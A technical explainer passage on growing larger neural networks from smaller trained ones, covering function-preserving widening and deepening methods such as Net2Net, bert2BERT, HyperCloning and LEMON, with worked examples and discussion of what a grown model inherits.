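# Growing larger neural networks from smaller trained ones, and what the larger network inherits

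## What it means to grow a trained network

Growing a neural network means building a larger network (the child) from the weights of a smaller, trained one (the parent), then continuing training at the larger size. The child starts with the parent's weights, copied, padded or otherwise rearranged to fit, whereas an ordinary new network starts with random numbers. The practice is also called "model growth" or "warmstarting", which Mallik, Janowski and colleagues treat as synonyms in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), and "model expansion", the term used in *LEMON* (2023).

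People grow networks mainly to save computation, since the larger network need not relearn what the smaller one has already learned. Growing in stages also produces a working model at each size. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a family of language models with about 2 billion, 5 billion, 9 billion and nearly 119 billion parameters. Each model after the first was grown from the one before it, and all were trained on single eight-GPU machines.

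It is hard to tell how common growing trained networks is outside research papers. Mallik and colleagues find it largely absent from production pipelines. Shravan calls it an open secret that many laboratories use and few document, and can point to several published cases. One piece of Shravan's evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report only that it had extrapolated the model's performance from smaller training runs, which doesn't require reusing their weights.

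### Weights, layers and size

A neural network consists of simple units, often called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains in its introduction to the technology. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In symbols, layer i computes

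h⁽ⁱ⁾ = φ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾),

where h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ is the list of numbers coming up from the layer below, W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the table of weights, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Widening a single layer changes two tables of weights, because the layer needs weights for its new units and the layer above needs weights for its new inputs. By the usual estimate, a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has roughly 12Ld² weights apart from its vocabulary tables, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. Doubling the depth therefore doubles this count, while doubling the width quadruples it. The growth factor is the ratio of the larger network's parameter count to the smaller one's, so it is about 2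 when the depth doubles and about 4 when the width doubles.

### The transformer block

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vector passes through the whole network, and each block adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. After the last block, a final table of weights turns the vector into scores for each possible next token.

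In the version that Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, write out in full, a block takes the stream x and updates it twice:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token by multiplying the token's normalized vector by learned tables. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the head passes along. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector into a wider inner layer, typically four times the width of the stream, applies the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to width d. Norm, the normalization step, divides a vector by the root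 mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor, which keeps the numbers in a steady range.

Gesmundo and Maile list six sizes in this design that a developer can increase: the inner width of the feed-forward layer, the number of heads, the length of each head's values, the length of its keys and queries, the width of the residual stream, and the number of blocks. Adding a block is easy because its outputs are added to the stream, so a new block that outputs zero leaves the stream unchanged. Widening the stream is harder because normalization uses the root mean square of all d entries. Even padding the stream with zeros changes that average, and therefore the normalized values of the original entries.

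Developers train such a model in two broad stages. Pretraining on very large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then refines the base model for use through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which includes rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Most of the manners users recognize in an assistant, such as declining certain requests, come from post-training.

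### Function preservation

A growth operator is the rule that turns the parent's trained weights θ into the child's starting weights θ′. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, set a condition for such rules that most later work has adopted. If f is the parent and g the child, the operator should choose θ′ so that

for all x, f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′).

An operator that meets the condition is function-preserving. *LEMON* calls the same property "lossless". Requiring equality for all x is stricter than requiring the same benchmark score or average error, since two networks can match on those and still disagree on thousands of individual inputs. A function-preserving child agrees with its parent on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. It therefore starts with all of the parent's observable behavior, including its correct answers, mistakes, memorized passages, and responses to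 maliciously constructed prompts. Establishing this requires no experiment beyond checking that the code is correct and that rounding errors are small.

The child is guaranteed to match the parent only until the first training step. For example, a parent with one hidden unit might compute f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x). Adding a second unit with an output weight of zero gives the child g(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 0·ReLU(x), which computes the same function. Both give 6 for x = 1. Each network then takes one gradient step on the example x = 1 with correct answer 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. In both networks, the weight 3 falls to 2.98 and the weight 2 falls to 1.97. In the child, the output weight of the new unit also changes, from 0 to −0.01. The parent now gives 5.8706 for x = 1 and the child gives 5.8606, because the child has trainable weights that the parent lacks.

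In real training, more factors make the child network differ from its parent. The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, keeps running averages of past updates and follows a schedule of step sizes. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) notes that both can alter what happens after growth, even when the child starts with almost exactly the parent's error. A developer also usually trains the child on different data from the parent's, which is a larger change than anything in the toy case.

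Chen and colleagues valued function preservation because the child immediately performs as well as the parent, and any later change is an improvement as long as each step is. Improvement here is measured by the training objective, so a language model's average error can fall steadily while it loses a particular answer or stops refusing a particular kind of request.

Growth operators don't have to preserve the network's function, although *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) describes function preservation as a core tenet of their design. In experiments by Mallik and colleagues, networks grown by shrinking the inherited weights and adding random noise to them trained better than networks grown with Net2Net's widening rule, even though the operator did not preserve the function. The equation above does not hold for a child made this way, even at the start of its training, so any claim about what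 the child kept must be supported by measurements.

An older approach preserved the old units by freezing their input weights. Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990), began with a network that had no hidden units and added them one at a time. They trained each candidate unit until its output correlated as strongly as possible with the network's remaining error, then installed it and froze its input weights permanently. They objected that ordinary training changes all the weights at once, so each unit has to adapt to others that are also changing. On a classic test, telling apart two interlocking spirals, their method succeeded in all 100 trials and built 15 hidden units on average. Chen and colleagues contrasted their own method with this one, arguing that it is safe to train every weight when the child starts as an exact copy of the parent's function.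 Freezing guarantees that the old feature detectors survive, although the output weights that use them keep changing. When every weight is trained, experiments are needed to find out whether any of the old feature detectors survive.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and training from scratch

Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, but the network stays the same size. Each weight has an obvious counterpart from before fine-tuning, so one can subtract the two sets of weights and study the difference. After growth, the weights no longer pair up this simply. Researchers who trace model ancestry use the words "parent" and "child" for fine-tuning too, and some of what a fine-tuned model inherits is already known. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), adversarial prompts optimized on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants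 than prompts optimized on unrelated models.

Distillation passes on behaviour and no weights. A student network, usually with fresh weights of its own, trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. In the original form, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student matches the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. With language models, developers now often just train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Shravan separates distillation from growth by direction, large to small against small to large. That is the usual pattern, but people have also distilled a model into a student of identical design, so direction cannot be what defines it. The firmer distinction is what crosses over: outputs in distillation, weights in growth. (The vocabulary of *Net2Net* can mislead here, because Chen and colleagues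 call their parent the "teacher" and their child the "student" although they copy weights.)

A function-preserving child can, before further training, reproduce every passage its parent can, whereas a distilled student may not inherit what its teacher memorized. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students acquired the teacher's general abilities but not most of the specific training examples that only the teacher had memorized. Earlier work on machine translation found that students typically do inherit their teacher's memorization, so the result depends on the setting.

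To be worthwhile, growing a network has to take less compute than training a network of the same final size from random weights. Training from scratch is also the control for any claim about what the larger network inherits.

### What a child might inherit

A grown model that translates French well may have inherited this ability from its parent, or it may have learned French from its own training text, as any network of that size would have. Testing for inheritance therefore requires a control, which is a network of the child's size trained from random weights on the parent's and the child's data together. Researchers can then measure a property, such as the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model refuses, in the parent, the control, and the child after a given amount of further training. The child has inherited the property to the extent that it stays closer to the parent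 than the control does. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* uses a comparable rule for distillation, counting a memorized example as inherited only if both teacher and student have memorized it and a baseline model has not. Few studies of growth include such a control for anything except training loss and benchmark scores.

Three sorts of property can pass from parent to child, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

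Abilities are what a model can do, such as translating, writing code or recalling a fact. Dispositions are what it tends to do, such as refusing a kind of request, flattering the user or favouring one answer among several it is equally able to give. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalise this difference in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their model, an ability of strength θ gives a chance of success σ(a(θ − b)) on a task of difficulty b. This is an S-shaped curve whose steepness is set by a, and it only rises with θ, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a disposition, which they call a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity lies within a certain band. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of one half, and 500 dollars with a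 probability of one in a hundred. The middle offer is worth most on average, but a model that is able to work this out can still miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

Further pretraining after growth supports abilities more consistently than dispositions. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and most abilities help with that, so each step tends to preserve them in the larger network, or restore them if growth did damage. Pretraining supports a disposition in the same way only where the training text happens to display it. Abilities will therefore probably last longer than dispositions, but this is a conjecture from the form of the training objective, and an experiment could well contradict it.

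Traces are patterns in a model's weights that identify its ancestor, however the model behaves. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) defines two models as related if they inherit weights from a common source, so a student distilled from fresh weights is unrelated to its teacher "even if it mimics the outputs perfectly". Conversely, a child can train for so long that it no longer acts like its parent, while its weights still show where they came from. Thakur and Khoury's test distinguished descendants from distilled imitations without error on small language models, but it requires both networks to have the same number of blocks and the same stream width, so it cannot compare a parent with a child that has gained blocks or width.

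Which dispositions there are to inherit depends on when in its own training the parent was copied.

A base model picks up tendencies such as stereotypes and turns of phrase from its training text, but it has little trained habit of refusal for a larger model to inherit. A post-trained model does have such habits, and a larger model grown from it by a function-preserving method starts with all of them. The developer then usually continues pretraining the larger model on general text, which contains few refusals, and may post-train it again afterwards. If the finished model declines a harmful request, the habit may come from the original model or from the second round of post-training, and distinguishing the two requires a control that went through the same second round.

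## Making a network wider without changing what it computes

The standard way to widen a trained layer is to duplicate some of its units and scale down the copies' outgoing weights so that they sum to the original unit's. Chen and colleagues introduced this operator in *Net2Net* as Net2WiderNet, and most later methods for transformers correct or modify it.

### Duplicating units

Suppose the parent's layer has n units and the child's should have q, a larger number. Net2WiderNet begins with a mapping g that assigns a parent unit to every child unit:

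g(j) = j, for j ≤ n

g(j) = a random choice from 1, 2, …, n, for j > n

The child's first n units correspond one to one to the parent's, and each extra unit copies a parent unit chosen at random. The choices are independent, so one parent unit may gain several copies while another gains none.

The operator then fills in the weights. Child unit j takes over the incoming weights of parent unit g(j) unchanged, so every copy computes the same number as the original. The next layer would now count that number several times over. To prevent this, the operator divides each copy's outgoing weights by the number of child units that share the same source. If W stands for the parent's tables and U for the child's,

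U⁽ⁱ⁾[k, j] = W⁽ⁱ⁾[k, g(j)]

U⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾[j, h] = W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾[g(j), h] / c(j),

where c(j) is the number of child units, j included, whose source is g(j).

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weight 4. On the input (2, 1), the first unit computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, the second computes ReLU(4 + 1) = 5, and the output is 3·1 + 4·5 = 23. Duplicating the second unit adds a third with the same incoming weights, so it also computes 5. Each copy gets half of the original outgoing weight of 4, so the output is still 3·1 + 2·5 + 2·5 = 23. The two copies compute the same value as each other on every input, so the wider network always gives the same output as the original.

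To widen several layers at once, a developer draws a separate mapping for each. In the table of weights between two widened layers, the developer copies and divides weights on the input side according to the lower layer's mapping, and copies weights on the output side according to the upper layer's. Anything else attached to a unit has to follow the same mapping. Batch normalization, for instance, gives every unit its own learned scale, and a new unit with the incoming weights of unit 3 and the scale of unit 7 would compute something that neither of them computed. Chen and colleagues worked out these rules by hand for the network they used.

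In practice they often added a little noise to the copies, so the child matched the parent only approximately. Identical copies receive identical gradients and would otherwise stay identical. They recommended adding the noise to every copy except the first, unless training already includes randomization that treats the copies differently, such as dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

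Duplication is one of several exact ways to widen a layer. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, compares it with two others. Network Morphism, from earlier work, sets either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the new units to zero, so that they contribute nothing at first. Painter's own method adds units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. In the example above, a pair with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights 5 and −5 would contribute 15 − 15 = 0, and the output would still be 23.

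All three methods preserve the function, but they produce different hidden layers. After Net2WiderNet, every hidden unit in the wider network computes the same thing as a unit in the original. A cancelling pair can compute something new, because its incoming weights can take any values. Painter found that networks widened with such pairs later learned a more diverse set of image filters, although reviewers of the original 2019 submission objected that the networks it tested performed poorly.

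Chen and colleagues tested Net2WiderNet on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using an image-recognition network of the Inception design. To make the parent, they reduced the number of channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) in each Inception module by a factor of √0.3, to about 55% of the usual number. Since this shrank both the inputs and outputs of most layers, those layers kept about 30% of their parameters. They trained this parent, widened it to the standard size and continued training. The child came close to its final validation accuracy after about 3 million minibatches (small batches of training examples). A network of the same size that started from random weights reached the same accuracy but needed roughly 2 million more. Widening the parent with random weights instead of copied ones also led to slower convergence than Net2WiderNet.

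Starting from the smaller network therefore saves about 40% of the larger network's training, not counting the training of the smaller one. Chen and colleagues concluded that a network's size determines the accuracy it can reach, and that starting as an imitation of a smaller network does no lasting harm. This experiment supports that conclusion for one architecture. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the larger network kept the smaller one's particular mistakes.

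### Why transformers are harder to widen

Net2WiderNet relies on each unit's output passing through a nonlinear function separately from the others before going to the next layer. This isn't true in several parts of a transformer.

Duplicating every entry of an attention head's queries and keys changes what the head computes. The head multiplies each entry of a query by the matching entry of a key, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Duplication doubles the sum but increases the divisor only by a factor of √2, so every score is √2 times too large and the head concentrates its attention more than it did in the smaller network. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) correct this in *Scaling Smart* by multiplying the query weights by 1/√2.

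Duplicating whole heads is simpler than enlarging each one, and each copy attends exactly as the original did. Mallik and colleagues widen their language models this way. They leave the duplicated query, key and value weights unscaled and divide only the output weights, which combine the heads' outputs, by the number of copies.

The condition is stricter for the residual stream, because all blocks add to it and so must use the same mapping for its entries. Suppose the stream holds (a, b) and the child widens it to (a, b, a), while the next block's output (c, d) becomes (c, d, d). The sum is (a + c, b + d, a + d), and its third entry doesn't match any entry in the parent's stream. A developer can widen the feed-forward layer of a single block without changing the rest of the network, but has to widen the stream in all blocks at once.

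Normalization causes the most trouble, because the root mean square (RMS) depends on every entry of the stream. Suppose the parent's stream has two entries, 3 and 4. Their RMS is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54. The result of widening depends on how the developer fills the new entries:

| Stream vector | RMS | Values of 3 and 4 after division |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the parent | 3.54 | 0.85 and 1.13 |
| (3, 3, 4, 4), even duplication | 3.54 | 0.85 and 1.13 |
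| (3, 4, 4), uneven duplication | 3.70 | 0.81 and 1.08 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0), zero padding | 2.50 | 1.20 and 1.60 |

Repeating every entry the same number of times doesn't change the mean of the squares, so the RMS stays the same. Padding with zeros reduces the RMS by the same factor for every vector. Doubling the width this way divides the RMS by √2, so multiplying the normalization's learned gains by 1/√2 restores the original values. For example, gains of 1.20 and 1.60 become 0.85 and 1.13.

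No such correction exists for uneven duplication, because the error depends on the input. With (3, 4), the duplicated entry is the larger one, so the RMS rises from 3.54 to 3.70. If the next token's stream is (4, 3), the same mapping gives (4, 3, 3), and the RMS falls from 3.54 to 3.37. A gain is fixed, so it cannot compensate for both. This matters because developers often want a width that isn't a multiple of the old one, such as 768 from 512.

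A smaller complication arises in the many models that use one table both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to produce the next-token scores at the end. If the wider stream holds two copies of the original, the table needs plain copies of its weights for the first use but halved copies for the second. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* gives the child two separate tables. *LEMON* keeps the shared table and scales down the normalization just before the scores.

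Even when the child's output exactly matches the parent's, the sizes of its internal signals affect how it trains. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, point out that normalization controls the size of a block's input but not the size of what the block adds to the stream. If widening makes these additions too large or too small relative to the stream, later blocks receive a mixture in proportions they were not trained on. They widened a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers) halfway through a 200-billion-token training run. Rescaling the weights to keep the signals' RMS steady made the loss jump more at widening but lowered the final loss for every method they tried for initializing the new weights.

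### bert2BERT: nearly exact and deliberately inexact

*bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extended Net2WiderNet to transformers, testing mainly on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Its first method, function-preserving initialization, copies and divides weights as Net2WiderNet does, duplicates whole attention heads, and uses the same mapping for every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

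They accepted a gap at the normalization step and measured how much it mattered. When they widened a 12-layer BERT from width 384 to 768, its loss on the word-filling task was 1.89 before and after. When they widened one from 512 to 768, where the units cannot all be duplicated the same number of times, the loss rose from 1.67 to 1.70. Random starting weights gave a loss of about 10.4. Copying the 512-wide parent's tables into the larger ones and filling the remaining space with random numbers gave 6.45, so most of what the parent had learned was unusable without the division step.

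A rise of 0.03 is small, and Chen, Yin and colleagues ignored it, which was reasonable given their goal of saving computation. But 0.03 is an average, so the change could be larger on a few inputs.

In their second method, advanced knowledge initialization, they deliberately let the network's function change. To widen a layer, the method first adapts the weights of that layer and the one above it so that both can accept the wider input. It then keeps all of the layer's units and adds units sampled from the layer above. For example, the extra heads in layer 3 are copies of heads from layer 4. A larger network made this way starts with a higher loss than one made by function-preserving initialization, and even a higher loss than one padded with random numbers.

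It nevertheless learned faster. Growing a 12-layer model from width 512 (54 million parameters) to width 768 (110 million) gave the following savings over training the larger BERT from scratch:

| Starting point for the larger BERT | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| Parent's weights padded with random numbers | 12.2% |
| Function-preserving initialization | 30.4% |
| Advanced initialization | 38.4% |
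| Advanced initialization with two-stage training | 45.2% |

The two-stage version used the first 5 of the 40 scheduled passes through the data to train randomly chosen stacks of the lower layers, updating only the top few layers of each stack. Ordinary training of the whole network followed. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, all these models scored about the same as the one trained from scratch, with averages between 85.5 and 86.0. For a GPT model of the same dimensions, trained to predict the next word, advanced initialization with ordinary training saved 47%. The savings depended heavily on the parent model. When the parent had half the layers and 35 million parameters, the full method saved only 23.9%, and padding with random numbers saved nothing.

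Chen, Yin and colleagues offer two reasons why the inexact version did better. Units from another layer differ from the ones already present, so the larger network avoids identical copies. The layer above may also supply more advanced features that the layer can use early. Their comparison suggests that variety is not the whole explanation, because borrowing units from the layer below gave worse results, even though those units would be just as different from the existing ones. They left open which combination of layers works best.

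The borrowing also does less damage than you would expect from the starting loss. Neighbouring layers in a trained transformer tend to do similar work, and Chen, Yin and colleagues found the attention patterns of both source layers well preserved in a newly initialized child. The child therefore inherits working parts of its parent, although it does not reproduce the parent's overall behaviour.

### HyperCloning: noise that cancels

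Samragh and colleagues, at Apple, avoid the normalization problem by permitting only whole-number multiples of the old width. In their method, HyperCloning, every internal vector x of the parent appears in the child as (x, x), or as more copies for larger multiples. Every entry is copied the same number of times, so the mean, variance and RMS stay the same, and the child's normalization layers need only repeated copies of the parent's gains.

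Each table of weights W inside the network then has to turn a doubled input into a doubled output. HyperCloning builds the larger table from four blocks:

| | First half of input | Second half of input |
|---|---|---|
| **First half of output** | W/2 + η₁ | W/2 − η₁ |
| **Second half of output** | W/2 + η₂ | W/2 − η₂ |

Here η₁ and η₂ are tables of random numbers. On the input (x, x), the first half of the output is

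(W/2 + η₁)x + (W/2 − η₁)x = Wx,

and the second half is Wx for the same reason. With single numbers in place of tables, let W = 6, η₁ = 1 and η₂ = −0.5. The parent turns an input of 2 into 12. The child receives (2, 2) and computes 4·2 + 2·2 = 12 in its first half and 2.5·2 + 3.5·2 = 12 in its second.

The noise cancels only while the two halves of the input are equal. Once training makes them differ slightly, say (2, 2.1), the halves of the output become 12.2 and 12.35, and the child has begun to use its extra width. Net2WiderNet's noise, by contrast, changes the output from the start.

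The cancelling noise made little difference. Samragh and colleagues compared the four-block table with and without noise, and also tried a diagonal version, which places two copies of W side by side with zeros between them so they do not interact. All the versions worked better than random starting weights. The diagonal version helped least, though noise improved it slightly, and the four-block versions did best with or without noise. Samragh and colleagues therefore left the noise out of their main method, which meant they did not have to choose its size.

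They used the method to double the width of models from three open families, OPT, Pythia and OLMo, producing children of 1.3, 1.4 and 2.9 billion parameters. The children were 2.2 to 4 times faster to reach the final accuracy of networks trained from random weights, averaged over ten benchmark tasks, and they finished with higher accuracy. These speedups don't count the parents' training, which in one case was far longer than the child's. The OLMo parent was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and its child on about 250 billion. Samragh and colleagues respond that such parents are free to download. It's true that a developer doesn't have to pay for the parent's training, but the child still benefits from training that the network started from random weights never had.

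Samragh and colleagues found that the grown models tended to lose ability early in training and recover it later. This was most visible in the OLMo case, where the child began with exactly its parent's accuracy and the first stretch of training lowered it. They call this catastrophic forgetting and leave its cause open. They also grew the same OPT child from three versions of its parent, which had trained on 16, 32 and 64 billion tokens. Better parents produced children with higher benchmark accuracy, especially at the beginning, but the gap narrowed as training went on.

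### Padding with zeros: six exact expansions

Gesmundo and Maile take the other route and fill the new space with zeros, though only where zeros are needed. Their rule of thumb is that a new component may compute anything, provided that nothing it computes reaches the old part of the network at first. The six sizes of a transformer that a developer can increase then need the following treatment:

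| What grows | New weights that must start at zero | Change to old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inner width of the feed-forward layer | Outgoing weights of the new inner units | None |
| Number of attention heads | Output weights of the new heads | None |
| Length of each head's values | Output weights of the new value entries | None |
| Length of keys and queries, from k to k′ | Weights that produce the new key entries | Multiply key weights by √(k′/k) |
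| Width of the residual stream, from h to h′ | All weights that write to the new stream entries | Multiply normalization gains by √(h/h′) |
| Number of blocks | Output weights and bias of the new block | None |

The first three rows work like the extra hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero. In the fourth, the new key entries are zero, so they add nothing to the dot product of query and key, but the head now divides by √k′ instead of √k. Multiplying the old key weights by √(k′/k) cancels this change. HyperCloning needs the opposite correction, because duplication makes the scores too large.

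Widening the stream takes the most work. The tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the output tables of every attention and feed-forward layer, must produce zeros in the new entries, so that the stream has the form (x, 0) throughout the network. The gains must be multiplied by √(h/h′). When the width doubles, this is the factor 1/√2 from the example. The numbers that multiply the new entries in later tables can have any value, since those entries are zero.

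Gesmundo and Maile prove that each of the six expansions is exact. A developer can combine them freely, apply them at different moments in training and, except for the one that widens the stream, use them in only some blocks. The zero-padding correction works for any ratio of widths, so going from 512 to 768 is no harder than doubling. The proof omits the tiny constant that most implementations of normalization add to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. Strict equality requires shrinking that constant too, as *LEMON* does. Gesmundo and Maile don't compare training runs, so they don't show which values for the free weights would train best.

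The choice of widening method can affect the results of later training, even when each method exactly preserves what the parent computes. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* doubled the width of a parent with about 8 million parameters in two such ways: duplicating it, and placing it in one half of the child with the other half initially inactive. Duplication performed better in all the short runs, but the half-inactive child performed better in some of the longer ones.

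### LEMON: uneven widths and unequal shares

Awkward widths come up in full-sized models. Llama-3-Motif, a language model with improved Korean, was built from Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose stream is 8,192 entries wide. According to *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), its developers added layers and then widened the model to 9,216, an increase of one eighth, using masks that at first cancelled the new neurons' effect.

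*LEMON* handles such cases for models that use layer normalization, the predecessor of RMS normalization used in BERT and many image models. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. Padding with zeros would shift that average, so *LEMON* pads the stream with the average itself. The vector (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 3.5). Its average is still 3.5, so the subtraction gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.41, a factor of √(2/3), and multiplying the gains by √(2/3) cancels the change. The padded entry is zero after normalization, so it doesn't affect the rest of the block. Widening from 512 to 768 entries gives the same factor because the proportions are the same.

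*LEMON* produces this padding in each block's output by adding output units whose weights are the average of the existing units' weights. For RMS normalization, it pads with zeros, as Gesmundo and Maile do. In transformers of the original BERT design, which normalize the stream itself after each addition, *LEMON* works only when the new width is a multiple of the old one.

*LEMON* also changes how duplicated units share their outgoing weight. Net2WiderNet divides it equally, but any split that adds up to the original weight preserves the function. In the earlier example, the outgoing weight of 4 could split into 3 and 1, and the output would still be 3·1 + 3·5 + 1·5 = 23. Because the copies have different outgoing weights, they receive different gradients and can learn different features. This removes the need for the noise that Net2WiderNet adds, so the child starts with exactly the same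 function as its parent.

*LEMON* grew vision transformers, which classify images, from 6 layers to 12 and from a width of 384 or 512 to 768. The grown networks needed 130 passes through ImageNet to match a network trained from scratch for 300, which is 56.7% fewer. When only the width changed, from 384 to 768 at 12 layers, 85 passes were enough. For BERT, the method reduced training by 25.5% when starting from the narrower network and 33.2% from the wider one. Some of the reduction came from lowering the learning rate sooner than usual, but *LEMON* still did better than competing methods that used the same schedule.

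Both of bert2BERT's initializations did worse on the vision transformers than training from scratch, so the savings measured on BERT and GPT do not necessarily carry over to other kinds of transformer. The larger networks made with *LEMON* computed exactly the same function as the smaller ones they were grown from, but they lost accuracy as soon as training resumed. A lower learning rate made this initial drop smaller but led to worse final accuracy, and the rate that gave the best final accuracy caused the largest drop.

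## Inserting new layers that at first change nothing

A developer can deepen a trained network without changing its function by inserting layers whose output equals their input. *Net2Net* also introduced this method, under the name Net2DeeperNet. Each new layer's weights start as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and returns any vector unchanged.

### Identity layers

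Suppose a layer of the parent computes h = φ(Wᵀx). The child replaces it with two layers,

h = φ(Uᵀφ(Wᵀx)),

where U starts as the identity matrix. Multiplying by U has no effect, but the signal now passes through the nonlinear function twice. The child therefore matches the parent only if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every v.

ReLU meets this condition. It turns −3 into 0 and leaves 5 as 5, and applying it again changes neither result. The logistic sigmoid, φ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), doesn't meet it, since φ(0) = 0.5 but φ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Choosing a different U doesn't help because, as Chen and colleagues point out, no sigmoid layer can act as an identity over the whole range required.

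Batch normalization subtracts each unit's average over a minibatch and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. If a new layer uses it, the developer has to choose the scale and bias so that they undo the normalization. If a unit has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, normalization turns the value 8 into (8 − 2)/3 = 2, and a scale of 3 and a bias of 2 turn it back into 8. The developer must run training data through the network to estimate the average and standard deviation, and errors in these estimates make the match less exact.

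Chen and colleagues tested the operator on an Inception network whose convolutional layers come in pairs, one with a vertical filter and one with a horizontal filter. For each pair, they added two more pairs that began as identities. The deeper network reached good accuracy much faster than an equally deep one that started from random weights. They then added four pairs to every Inception module and reached 78.5% on ImageNet's validation images, a record at the time. They didn't have the resources to train this larger network from scratch, so the record doesn't show that growing it gave higher accuracy than training it from random weights would have.

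### Blocks that add zero

Insertion is easier in a transformer, where a block computes x + F(x) and so changes nothing if F outputs zero. The choice of nonlinear function doesn't matter, and there are no statistics to estimate. The error signal also passes back through the block unchanged, so on the first training step the parent's weights receive the same gradients as without the new block.

The ways to make F zero differ in which new weights can start learning. The gradient for a table of weights combines the table's inputs with the error signal from later layers. If either is zero, the table doesn't change.

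A tiny block, y = x + b·ReLU(ax), shows how a new layer can learn even though it changes nothing at first. Let x = 1, let the correct answer be 2, and use half the squared error as the loss with a learning rate of 0.1. The incoming weight a = 2 is copied from a trained block, and the outgoing weight b starts at 0. The output is 1, so the error is −1. The gradient for b is −1·ReLU(2) = −2, which moves b to 0.2. The gradient for a is −1·b = 0, so a stays at 2. On the second step b is no longer zero, so a receives a gradient of −0.12, and both weights change from then on.

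If a and b both start at 0, training never changes them. The gradient for b is zero because the ReLU outputs zero, and the gradient for a is zero because multiplying by b reduces the error signal to zero. A transformer block whose parameters all start at zero has the same problem. Any output biases can learn, but they only add the same vector to every token.

*LEMON* zeroes only the last weight table of each attention and feed-forward module in a new layer, so the layer can still learn. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) incorrectly describes it as setting entire new layers to zero. *LEMON* also has a version without zeros, in which duplicated units get opposite outgoing weights so that their contributions cancel. In that version, all the weight tables in the block receive gradients on the first step.

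In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) put the zeros at the start of the module instead. They double the depth of a GPT-2 model by adding an identity block after every existing block. In each new block, they set the scale and bias of the normalization to zero, along with the biases of all the linear layers, so attention and the feed-forward layer receive and produce only zeros.

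This works in GPT-2, even though the large weight tables get no gradient on the first step because their inputs are all zero. GPT-2's nonlinear function has a slope of one half at zero, so the error signal still passes back through the copied tables to the normalization. The first step changes the normalization's scale and bias, which makes the tables' inputs nonzero, and the tables start learning on the next step.

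*LLaMA Pro* (2024) explains why the same trick breaks down in Meta's Llama models. Their feed-forward layer transforms its input z in two ways and multiplies the results:

F(z) = (SiLU(zW₁) ⊗ zW₂)W₃,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is also zero at zero, and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. When z = 0, both factors are zero, and a small change in z leaves the product flat, just as x² is flat at x = 0. No error signal reaches the normalization, so its weights stay at zero and the feed-forward layer never starts learning. The derivation in *LLaMA Pro* covers only this half of the block. Attention's values depend on z without any such product, so the normalization before attention does receive a gradient, and that half can learn.

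Zeroed normalization also fails in the original BERT design, where normalization comes after the addition. As Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, point out, the new block would then output zeros and erase everything below it. They use a mask that works in either design:

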